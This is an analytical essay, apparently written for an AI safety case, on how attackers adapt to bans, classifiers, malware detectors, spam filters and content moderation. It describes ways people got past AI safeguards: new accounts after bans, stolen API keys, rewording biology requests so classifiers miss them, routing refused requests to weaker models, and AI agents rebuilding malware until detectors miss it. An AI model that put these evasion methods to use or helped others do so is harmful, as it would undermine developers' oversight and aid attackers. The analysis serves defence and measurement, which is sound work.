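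Work inside a network was the clearest sign of a high-risk user. The 54 users who moved between computers had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Part of this difference comes from the scoring itself, which gives such activities the most weight. More surprisingly, risk was only weakly correlated with technical skill (0.28) and the number of techniques used (0.27). The group behind a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It differed from them in the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out many stages of an attack by itself. A safety case built on the assumption that only skilled attackers cause serious harm would overlook some of the riskiest users in this sample.

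Better detection could explain all of the rise in risk, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain part of it. The odds that an account in the sample was medium risk or higher rose from 0.50 to 1.28. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier users, relative to the others, the same rise would have appeared even if attackers had not changed. That would be a large improvement in one year, and the shift towards work inside networks suggests that attackers did change. But the shift was small, and if many accounts score just below medium risk, a small change in behavior can move a large share of them into that category.

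The team also says that more people are using AI for cyberattacks. That may well be true, but a sample chosen for its detail can't show a trend.

### New accounts and other people's keys

A ban delays a determined user only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave covert Claude access to life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve, and banned the accounts involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the operator was back within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions registered to new identities.

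Larger organisations keep accounts in reserve. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba was using Claude's answers to train its own models. Copying a model is quite different from planning an attack, but a well-funded criminal group could respond to a ban in the same way.

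Smaller groups can find the necessary tools online. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes public software that opens premium accounts automatically and relay services that pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If an AI developer bans one account in the pool, the others keep working. OpenAI (2025) banned a Russian-speaking malware developer who had also used several accounts, with proxies to hide where the traffic came from. The example safety case measures how long bans delay malicious users. That delay will probably shrink as these services spread, so an AI developer would have to keep measuring it.

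Other attackers steal access that somebody else pays for. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen access keys, which are codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. The hacktivist switched between keys to blend in with their owners' activity, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. In a separate case, criminals used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack others. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off its rightful owner, and the thief can switch to another stolen key.

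The hacktivist also used a method that had recently seemed possible only for states. In the espionage campaign of November 2025, which Anthropic suspects was state-sponsored, AI agents did much of the work without human direction. By September 2026 Anthropic had found this approach among every class of attacker it investigated, from lone individuals to a Russian espionage group that had AI rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The approach spread partly because free software now does much of what the first group had to build itself. If a developer had assumed in late 2025 that only states could run such attacks, that assumption would have been wrong within ten months.

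### Changing the request

People who keep their accounts can change what they ask for or how they describe it. The virus project continued after the ban, and its documents described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. A third researcher, who was redesigning toxins, told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

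The classifiers target novices, so they did not stop either of the last two projects, which were expert work with plausible medical uses. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. But someone who meant harm could send the same requests, and a classifier that uses only the request can't distinguish that person from the scientists. Anthropic concludes that it also needs to check who is asking and should offer its models' strongest biological capabilities only to verified users.

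Ordinary jailbreaks change more slowly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where people posted and voted on them. The paper used archived votes to estimate which jailbreaks people would have used each day, assuming that half the users pick popular ones and half pick those rising fastest.

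They then trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. When set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 harmless prompts, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week kept the miss rate at about 0.3%, and by the last month of data, retraining once a month worked just as well. The detector could be retrained on its own labels, so nobody had to label new prompts.

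Monthly retraining on the detector's own verdicts barely helped when the detector started with only one week of human-labelled prompts. The retrained detector also missed most attacks of kinds it had never encountered, catching 10% of the successful attacks from one automated method and 14% from another. A different approach caught 51% and 79%. It tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets the model to answer other harmful requests, so it doesn't depend on what the jailbreak looks like.

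Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it, so their figures measure how fast jailbreaks change as people share them and as models are trained to refuse the old ones. A developer can treat a month as the longest sensible interval between updates, but should expect to need updates much more often where attackers study the classifier. The prompts are from 2023, when most jailbreaks were handwritten.

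### Moving to another model

Besides using new accounts, the operator of the banned science platform changed its software to send biology requests to models with looser safeguards. It also tested new versions to make sure that requests Claude would refuse never reached Claude.

The Chinese AI company Zhipu wanted to train its own model on leading American models' answers to cybersecurity problems, and began with Anthropic's Fable. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu gave up on it. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

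OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI also found that more and more of the people it banned seemed to use several models, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they may use different models for different stages of their work. People who already use several models don't have to find a replacement when they lose one.

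Some malicious users run models that no company can cut off. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google reported in September 2026 that attackers use both commercial models and models anyone can download. A Chinese defence researcher described in Anthropic's report ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and a weapons group in Yemen had built simulation tools that would keep working without Claude.

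Malicious users still find commercial models attractive. Early in 2026, Google examined Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent AI model, and found that it ran on jailbroken commercial models. Its operators would have had little reason to rely on models they could lose access to if downloadable ones had worked equally well.

The effect of displacement depends on which model the attacker ends up using. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic thinks its classifiers on the stronger models forced this choice, and estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help. In this case the safeguards reduced the harm without stopping the user. Zhipu, by contrast, moved to another company's best model and may have lost little.

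### Why the best-guarded models show so little misuse

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of copying, involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable and best-guarded models. The others used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

Part of the difference has causes other than attackers' choices. The public could use Fable for only about two of those nine months, and only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 also passed suspicious cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so a criminal who tried Fable could be recorded as an Opus user. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable or new, so they can't be used to calculate each model's rate of misuse.

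The safeguards may also have deterred some people altogether. This would be the most favorable explanation for a safety case, since it would mean that attack pressure had fallen. But threat reports can provide little evidence for it, because a person who gives up leaves nothing to investigate. Restrictions did not deter at least one group, which attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and unsuccessfully tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model.

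There is more direct evidence that blocked users switch to other models. Zhipu's employees said they switched for weaker safeguards, and the science platform's operator wrote software to switch models automatically. These are only a few cases, all involving organised groups with several models to choose from, and nobody has published the share of blocked users who switch.

Anthropic must also have missed some misuse. The science platform's customers kept reaching Claude through services that don't store conversations, so investigators have little to read. An attacker using a stolen key looks like a paying customer. Detection also depends on what people choose to tell the model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) could describe one influence operation's precautions because its members had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports. More careful operators would not share such documents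 with the model.

If ten groups misused Fable and each had a one-in-twenty chance of being noticed, Anthropic would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding none of them. Anthropic could therefore find no misuse even if there was a fair amount of careful misuse, though probably not if there was misuse on the scale found on the other models.

Of the three explanations, displacement has the best evidence. Some misuse certainly goes undetected, and deterrence is possible but unproven. To tell the three apart, a developer would need to publish how many attempts it blocks on each model and how many people use that model. It could also review a random sample of unflagged accounts to estimate how much misuse it misses. Misuse is so rare that the sample would have to be large, and the review would intrude on many innocent users.

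### Attacks have to pay

There is a good argument that attackers do much less than they could. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year although many are easy to attack. They answered that someone who attacks people in bulk must make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs more than the accounts are worth. Many weaknesses are therefore never exploited, even though some victims would be profitable.

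The argument can be put into a formula. If an attack on one target costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in G, then the profit from n targets is

n(pG − c) − J

where J is a fixed cost, such as finding a jailbreak. Suppose that one attack in 100 succeeds and brings in $500. The average income is $5 per target. If the work costs $20 per target, the attacker loses $15 each time and has no reason to start. If AI cuts the cost to $2, the attacker makes $3 each time. The targets are no more vulnerable than before and the attacker is no greedier, but an attack that nobody bothered with has become a business.

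Cheaper labour therefore weakens the argument considerably. AI models are good at finding personal details such as a dog's name, and attackers who use stolen keys or free trials don't pay for the models. Google has seen attackers use them to map the departments of large companies and, in one case, to try to identify the exact computer that a target used. Anthropic also concludes that AI lowers attackers' costs, and expects targets that were once barely worth attacking to become worthwhile.

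How attackers use the savings also fits the economic argument, since a profit-seeking attacker has no reason to invent a new technique while old ones work. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Similarly, none of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely new kind of attack. A developer who looked only for new techniques would miss the increase in speed and scale.

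Attackers still face some limits. AI does not increase the value of a stolen record, and if more criminals compete for the same victims, each will earn less. In the cases that Anthropic studied, people still chose the targets and worked out how to turn stolen data into money, so these steps may become the bottleneck.

Safeguards can add to the attacker's costs through J. If we treat FAR.AI's estimates for a universal jailbreak as prices, an attacker who earns $3 per target must attack about 4,700 targets to recover the $14,000 for Claude Fable 5, but only 20 to recover the $58 for Grok 4.5. Fast patching therefore matters, because the attacker loses money on the $14,000 jailbreak if the developer fixes it before the attacker has reached about 4,700 targets. But as AI makes it quicker to attack thousands of targets, a fixed cost of this size protects less.

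The argument applies only to people who want money. The hacktivist published stolen political data for a cause, and spies work within a government's budget. Someone who wants to start a pandemic isn't seeking profit either, so a safety case for biological misuse can't assume that attacks will stop when they no longer pay. It has to rely on how few such people there are and how much they can do before they run out of time, money or skill.

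## Malware and the programs that detect it

The record of how attackers respond to being blocked is much longer for malware, software written to harm or spy on the people whose devices it runs on, than for AI models. Researchers have large collections of programs with known dates, so they can measure how fast a detector loses accuracy when nobody updates it. If an antivirus company assumed that attackers would not get stronger, its product would get much worse within a few years, though deliberate evasion is only part of the reason.

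### How the cycle works

The simplest detectors block any file that contains a signature, which is a pattern taken from a known malicious program. The malware's author then changes the program until the pattern is gone, and the antivirus company adds a new signature. Malware authors learned to automate these changes, so that each copy looks different but does the same thing. Antivirus companies could not list every version, so they added rules about suspicious features and, later, machine learning, in which a detector learns from many examples to tell malicious files from harmless ones. According to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), signatures match known threats, while the other methods try to catch new malware and versions that have changed enough to escape the signatures.

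Malware authors also test their programs before using them. According to research cited in *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, which scans a file with about 70 antivirus products, and revise the program until none detects it. Because VirusTotal shares its data with antivirus companies, criminals pay for counter-antivirus services, which run the same kind of scan in private.

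On May 27, 2025, police in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States shut down AVCheck, one of the largest sites for testing malware. Customers could test their malware there without raising alarms, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. The police also seized three related sites, including services that disguise malware. Such services cost $15 to $1,000, depending on how many tests a customer wanted, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. Criminals had used the seized sites for more than a decade, and the FBI linked one of them to the Ryuk ransomware group and at least 37 other investigations.

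The operation targeted AVCheck's customers as well as the service. Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes a fake login page that warned users, and reports that the investigation produced evidence of their identities. This may have deterred some of them, but nobody has published how many stopped or found another service. Other criminal services have recovered from similar operations. In June 2026 the police took down Amadey and StealC, two programs that steal passwords and other data, and Netherlands Police's *Operation Endgame* reports that it was not the first time.

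### Testing a detector on later malware

For years, researchers tested detectors in a way that hid most of the decay. They shuffled a collection of programs from several years, trained the detector on most of them and tested it on the rest. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts members of nearly every family into the training set. The detector then mostly has to recognise relatives of programs it was trained on, and some of those training programs were written later than the test programs. In real use, it has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained.

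Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, which is close to estimates of the real share. They scored detectors with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged apps that are malicious and R is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. With shuffled data, a well-known detector called DREBIN scored 0.91. When the team trained it only on apps from 2014 and tested it on those from 2015 and 2016, it scored 0.58. A second detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

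The team also found a subtler mistake. If the malicious apps in a collection are older than the harmless ones, a detector can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones. For instance, it might treat the use of a recent Android function as a sign that an app is safe.

To compare how detectors age, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure called area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

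Here f(k) is the detector's score in month k, and N is the number of months. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. Suppose a detector's F1 scores over five months are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The pair averages are 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40. They add up to 2.60, and dividing by four gives an AUT of 0.65.

A detector that scored 0.65 every month would have the same AUT. Someone who never retrains would prefer this steady detector, while someone who retrains every two months would prefer the first one. A safety case needs the monthly scores as well as the AUT, because an AUT of 0.65 can't show that the first detector had fallen to 0.30 by the fifth month. The real detectors differed in a similar way, with a deep-learning detector having a higher AUT than DREBIN over 24 months (0.64 against 0.58) even though DREBIN was better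 for the first few months.

### How fast newer detectors decay

Later work confirms that detectors decay, but at very different speeds. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trains Android detectors on apps from 2013 and tests them on apps from as late as 2025. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 Windows detectors. *Moirae* (2026) and *AsmRAG* (2026) each present a new detector and also report how older ones performed over time. The table gives accuracy for *Moirae* and F1 scores for the rest.

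| Source | Detector | Early score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kamol and colleagues | Android, trained on 2013 | 0.92 in 2014 | 0.40 in 2016–2017; 0.36 in 2018–2025 |
| *Moirae* | Android, trained on 2011–2016 | 92% in 2017 | 62% in 2021 |
| Ponte and colleagues | Windows, trained on files up to 2017 | 0.99 on files from the same period | 0.78 on files from 2019–2022 |
| *AsmRAG* | Windows | 0.95 in June–September 2023 | 0.91 in June–December 2024 |

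The Windows detector from *EXE-Bench* was the best of the 30. Another, which also scored 0.99 at first, fell to 0.52.

A detector's performance may hardly decline over a few weeks. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on files from 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. It caught 94.5% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless files.

Decay isn't always steady either. The performance of the best detectors in *EXE-Bench* rose and fell from one period to the next. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) suggests that this can happen when an old kind of malicious behaviour becomes popular again, which suddenly improves the score of a detector that already recognises it. A developer whose classifier starts catching more attacks therefore can't assume that attackers have become weaker, since they may have temporarily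 returned to an old method.

The dates are also uncertain. Ponte and colleagues had to rely on the creation date stored in each file, which its author can set to anything. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared this date with the day a file first appeared on VirusTotal for 2.9 million Windows files. They found many large discrepancies, which were about as common in harmless files as in malicious ones, and machine learning could not put the files in the right order. VirusTotal's dates are better but can be late, because some malware circulates for months or years before anyone submits it. The Windows figures from *EXE-Bench* are therefore good evidence that detectors decay, but they give only a rough estimate of how fast.

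### Evasion or ordinary change?

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists three reasons malware changes: its developers fix and extend it as they would any software, the tools they build it with change, and they disguise it to avoid detection. Only the disguise is a response to the detector. *LAMDA* (2025), which presents another large collection of Android apps, calls adaptation by malware authors the most significant cause of decay, but newer measurements make this less clear.

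Kamol and colleagues measured how much the features of apps had changed since 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malicious ones, especially in how their code is organised. A detector learns a boundary between the two groups, so it makes more mistakes when either group changes. This would explain why false alarms can rise along with missed malware. However, the amount of change doesn't show how much accuracy the detector loses, because a small change in one feature can matter more than a large change in another.

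*EMBER2024* provides the best evidence for separating evasion from ordinary change. Joyce and colleagues tested one detector on two difficult sets of malware, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files. The score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if the detector ranks every malicious file above every harmless one. The detector scored 0.90 on 2,709 files from families missing from the training data, and 0.57 on 6,315 files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first.

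Raff and Kapoor counted only 605 files, out of the 4,868 Windows files in the second set, that appeared after the training period, so the passing of time can't explain the lower score. The mix of files can't explain it either, since a set with more malware should make a high score easier to get. These files were hard to detect from the day they appeared. But the researchers chose them because detectors had missed them, and nobody knows how many of the malware writers had disguised their files on purpose.

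*EXE-Bench* adds that how well a detector ages and how well it resists attack are separate qualities. The detector that aged second best, with 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, scored 0.06 on a similar scale for withstanding deliberate changes to malicious files. The best detector scored 0.80 on that scale. A developer who showed that a classifier aged well would therefore have shown very little about how it performs against someone trying to beat it.

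No study gives the share of decay that is due to evasion. I think ordinary change causes much of the slow decline over several years, while evasion immediately makes a small number of programs very hard to detect. If so, the decay rate is a poor measure of attack pressure, because it would be above zero even if malware authors ignored detectors, and it could stay low while a few skilled authors got past every product.

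### The cost of keeping up

Defenders can slow the decay by retraining, but someone first has to identify which of the new programs are malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can check about 80 programs a day by hand. *DRMD* (2025) compares this with an estimate that up to 10,000 apps are submitted to Google Play each day.

Defenders can get most of the benefit of retraining from a small sample of apps. Without updates, DREBIN's AUT over two years was 0.58. The table shows the results of retraining it every month, either on the apps it classified with the least confidence or on all of them. The last column gives the time one company would need to process those apps at 80 a day.

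| Apps checked over two years | AUT | Days of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 709 | 0.71 | 9 |
| 3,589 | 0.78 | 45 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 900 |

Retraining doesn't stop the decay completely. Kamol and colleagues tested a detector that experts could update with 400 newly checked apps every month. It scored 0.96 on apps from 2014 but 0.71 on those from 2018 to 2025.

Attackers also used to have to rebuild a program by hand each time defenders recognised it. The Russian-linked espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 in its September 2026 report automated this work. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents kept changing and rebuilding the program until the product no longer detected it. Humans mainly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere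 in Europe, including government ministries and makers of military drones.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". A simple model shows why this could be true. Suppose defenders need d days to recognise each new version of a program, and the attacker then needs r days to replace it. The program goes undetected for a share of the time equal to

d / (d + r)

If both need ten days, the share is 50%. If AI cuts the attacker's time to an hour, it rises to 99.6%. If defenders then become ten times faster and need one day, it only falls to 96%. To get back to 50%, they would have to recognise every new version within an hour.

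In the model, each rebuild puts defenders back at the start. That is roughly true of signatures, but a rebuilt program still has to steal the same passwords or emails, and a detector that monitors behaviour may recognise it at once. Anthropic limits its own claim in this way, warning about relying on "static detections alone" and saying that capable attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory". It doesn't report how long a rebuild took, how many rounds there were or how often victims' security products caught the rebuilt versions. The case shows that an attacker can automate its half of the cycle, but not that defenders are now losing.

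Defenders have AI as well. *AsmRAG* uses a language model to compare a program's code with that of known malware. Its score fell from 0.97 to 0.95 over the same 18 months in which the older detector's fell from 0.95 to 0.91. *Moirae* uses several AI agents to run an app and examine its behaviour, without training them on earlier malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021. By 2021, however, it was missing almost a quarter of malicious apps, because some of them showed no malicious behaviour while the agents ran them.

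The comparison probably makes *Moirae* look better than it is. The language model behind it presumably learned from text written after 2021, which may have included descriptions of the same malware, while the older detectors had only examples from before 2017. Time-aware testing was meant to prevent this kind of mistake. These results also measure how detectors age, so they can't show how the new ones would do against a malware author who tests each version of a program on them.

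AI may help defenders most by checking new programs. Ponte and colleagues could retrain their best detector in four minutes once they had processed the files, so the slow step is finding out which files are malicious. An AI system that could do this reliably would remove the limit of 80 a day. So far, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's: AI reduces the work in each round for both sides, and defenders who depend on signatures have the most to lose.

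### What carries over to AI safeguards

Classifiers on AI models also become less accurate over time, as did the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months. AI developers could adopt time-aware testing without changing it, by training a classifier on requests up to a certain date and publishing its score for each later month. They should include harmless requests in the test, because people keep finding new uses for AI models, and a classifier may block more and more legitimate work even if attackers change nothing.

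The biggest difference is where attackers can practise. A malware author can test a thousand versions on a private copy of an antivirus product without its maker finding out. A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, so an attacker has to send every jailbreak attempt to the developer, who can record it, ban the account and train a classifier on it. Anthropic could describe GTG-20006's rebuilding process because the group ran it on Claude.

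This advantage depends on how good the monitoring is. Attackers can use stolen keys and pooled accounts to experiment without risking an account of their own, and the records of failed attempts may go unread. Attackers can also practise in private on a downloaded model, though this is less useful than having a copy of the real target, since attacks built on small open models did not work on GPT-5 in tests by Hofer and colleagues. But if the developer releases the target model for download, attackers have the same freedom as malware authors.

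Antivirus companies eventually learn about much of the malware they missed, because about 70 products examine the same files and some detect the malware sooner than others. Joyce and colleagues relied on this when they rescanned files at least 30 days after the files first appeared. An AI developer, by contrast, usually has only its own classifiers and staff to judge a conversation, and the user can act on the answer where the developer can't see. If the classifier misses a harmful request, there may be no later scan to reveal the mistake.

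## Spam, extremist videos and other banned content

Spammers and propagandists adapt to filters much as malware authors do, but they have to reach the public, so researchers can count their messages, accounts and followers. When Twitter and later Telegram removed Islamic State supporters, activity on both platforms fell and stayed lower, consistent with the weakening-adversary assumption, though some of it moved elsewhere. Spam and the video of the Christchurch shootings did not follow this pattern.

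### A game between a spammer and a filter

Most methods of finding patterns in data assume that the analysis doesn't change the data. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that this is false for spam, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. Regular retraining lets a filter follow changes in spam over time, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because it doesn't account for the filter itself causing some of those changes.

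Dalvi and colleagues therefore modelled filtering as a game. The filter gives each word a score, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in genuine mail. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer can change the message, but each change leaves the spammer worse off, and the spammer gains only if the message gets through.

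Suppose the threshold is 0 and a message contains the words "cheap" (+2) and "pills" (+3). The game then goes like this:

1. The filter blocks the message because its total is 5.
2. The spammer adds "syntax", "grammar" and "seminar", which score −2 each. The total falls to −1 and the message gets through. If each added word costs 1 and a delivered message is worth 20, the spammer is 17 better off.
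3. The filter's owner works out that the spammer would make this change, and treats the five words together as a possible disguise for the original two.

For the third step, the filter needs a new estimate of how likely spam is to look like the message that arrives, x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

The sum covers every message x that the spammer would send as x′, and the costs limit how many such messages there are. Disguising a message with a total of 50 would take 25 of the innocent words, which would cost more than the message is worth, so the spammer wouldn't do it.

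The team tested this on 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, with a simulated spammer who could add up to 20 words. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards. The filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 and blocked no genuine messages, while the ordinary one blocked two. Anticipation helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. In that case, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

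These results depend on generous assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the filter's owner has a sample of spam that the spammer hasn't yet altered. When the team let the game run for many rounds, it never settled. Words that the spammer added began to look suspicious, so the spammer dropped them until they looked innocent again. The filter's performance swung between two levels, so anyone who tested it only in a good round would have overestimated it. The spammer in this game also had only one trick, whereas real spammers invent new ones.

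### How Facebook tried to slow attackers down

Facebook had the same problem on a much larger scale. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that made 25 billion checks a day. The paper divides an attack into four phases. In the first, the attack runs unnoticed. In the second, Facebook has detected it and is building a response. In the third, the response is working but the attacker has not yet noticed. In the fourth, the attacker changes the attack, and the cycle starts again. Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases, when the attacker does the damage, and to lengthen the other two.

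One such cycle began with phishing messages, which trick people into revealing their passwords. The attackers used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines, which Facebook could easily filter. The attackers then added stray punctuation, images and formatting code. Facebook responded by using reports from users and the internet addresses that the messages came from. To get round that, the attackers needed networks of hijacked computers, which cost more than changing the messages. Facebook stopped this attack, but Stein and colleagues say similar ones happen all the time.

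Speed matters because attackers can use each stolen account to steal more. If an attacker starts with 100 accounts and the number doubles every hour, the attacker has 6,400 after six hours and 25,600 after eight, which is about how long Facebook took to detect one attack that the paper describes. Stein and colleagues therefore often prefer a quick response to a more accurate one. In their example, responding today with a false-positive rate of 2%, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than responding tomorrow with a rate of 1%, when it affects 100,000.

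Facebook hid its responses to lengthen the later phases. A suspected phisher could still see their own messages when the intended victims could not, so the phisher might not realise that anything had changed. An AI developer can seldom do this, because a jailbreaker who gets a refusal knows at once that the attempt failed.

The paper also gives a reason why attackers might weaken. A fake account is worth only what it earns before Facebook deletes it. If an account costs 50 cents to set up and earns 10 cents a day, the attacker profits only if it lasts more than five days. Stein and colleagues hope that early deletion will make attackers invest less, which would make the next attack easier to stop. They give no figures to show that the number of attackers fell.

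### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. According to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook's software hadn't flagged it either, because the company had few similar videos to train it on and footage from video games looks much the same. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. By then somebody had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, a message board.

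Facebook made a digital fingerprint of the video to block similar copies automatically. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. About one in five of the copies it found had got past the check at upload.

The fingerprint did not catch every copy because the copies differed so much. A core group kept re-editing the video to evade detection. Many other people evaded it accidentally by filming a television or recording their screens, and websites cut the footage into new formats. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and shared them with other companies. Facebook also began to compare soundtracks, which can reveal a copy even if the picture has changed too much to recognise.

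The 1.5 million copies came in about 800 versions, an average of nearly 1,900 copies per version. Most uploaders therefore needed no skill at evasion, because they could share a version that someone else had made. People who copy a published jailbreak likewise rely on someone else's skill.

Many of the uploaders weren't attackers in the usual sense. Some wanted to promote the killer's actions, but others were curious or wanted to condemn the violence, and news reports sent more people looking for the video. Attempts to upload it went from none to more than a million within a day. The example safety case uses a fixed number of attempts per year, which would not allow for a jump like this.

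Facebook's figures leave out the copies it missed. The company's own count of removed posts connected with the shootings later reached 4.5 million, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, which found videos of the attack still on Facebook a year afterwards.

### Islamic State on Twitter and Telegram

Matching had worked better against official propaganda from Islamic State (IS). Rosen attributes this to the fact that only a hard core of followers passed it on and mainstream media didn't rebroadcast it. Twitter also targeted the people who shared it, and says it suspended about 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and December 2017.

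*Disrupting Daesh*, a study by Conway and colleagues, measured the effect on 722 pro-IS accounts in early 2017 and compared them with earlier research.

| Pro-IS accounts on Twitter | 2014 | 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median number of followers | 177 | 14 |
| Median number of accounts followed | 257 | 33 |
| Share of accounts lost | 3.4% in five months, to January 2015 | at least 63% in four months |

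At first, suspensions made some IS supporters more determined. They took pride in being suspended and used shared hashtags to find each other again. But returning accounts rarely regained their old following. By April 2017 most supporters had also given up the names and pictures that identified them as IS supporters, which made it hard to keep a community together.

Suspensions explain this better than a general loss of interest in jihadist accounts would. Twitter suspended fewer than 20% of the accounts supporting other groups, such as the Taliban, within 70 days of their creation, compared with about 65% of pro-IS accounts. The median account supporting other groups had 13 times as many followers as the median pro-IS account. The comparison is imperfect, because IS was losing territory at the time and the researchers chose the other accounts for convenience.

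A core of committed Islamic State (IS) supporters stayed on Twitter. On April 3, 2017, 153 accounts, nearly all of them pro-IS, posted links to that day's official IS propaganda. Supporters had created 50 of these accounts the same evening for that purpose. About three quarters of the 50 were gone by the end of the next day, but by then supporters had created a similar number of new ones to share the next batch of propaganda.

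Most of the community moved to the messaging service Telegram, where the EU police agency Europol coordinated operations against jihadists in October 2018 and November 2019. ICSR's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (2021) compares the effects of these operations, using 7.8 million posts.

| New jihadist channels | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
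| Number created | 12 | 105 |
| Average lifespan | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day | 4.6 | 56.8 |

The first operation had only a modest effect. After the second, jihadist activity on Telegram dropped sharply and had not recovered when ICSR wrote its report. Telegram removed more than 5,000 accounts and bots in two days, compared with its usual 200 to 300, according to CyberScoop. It continued its crackdown afterwards, but GNET (2020) found that IS supporters still had some presence there about half a year later.

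Counting only new channels would have made it look as if the second operation had backfired. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a rough estimate that new channels posted about 83,000 messages over their lifetimes after the second operation, compared with about 17,000 after the first. This suggests that the remaining supporters were working harder to rebuild while jihadist activity as a whole fell. Attackers can therefore increase their effort even as they become less successful.

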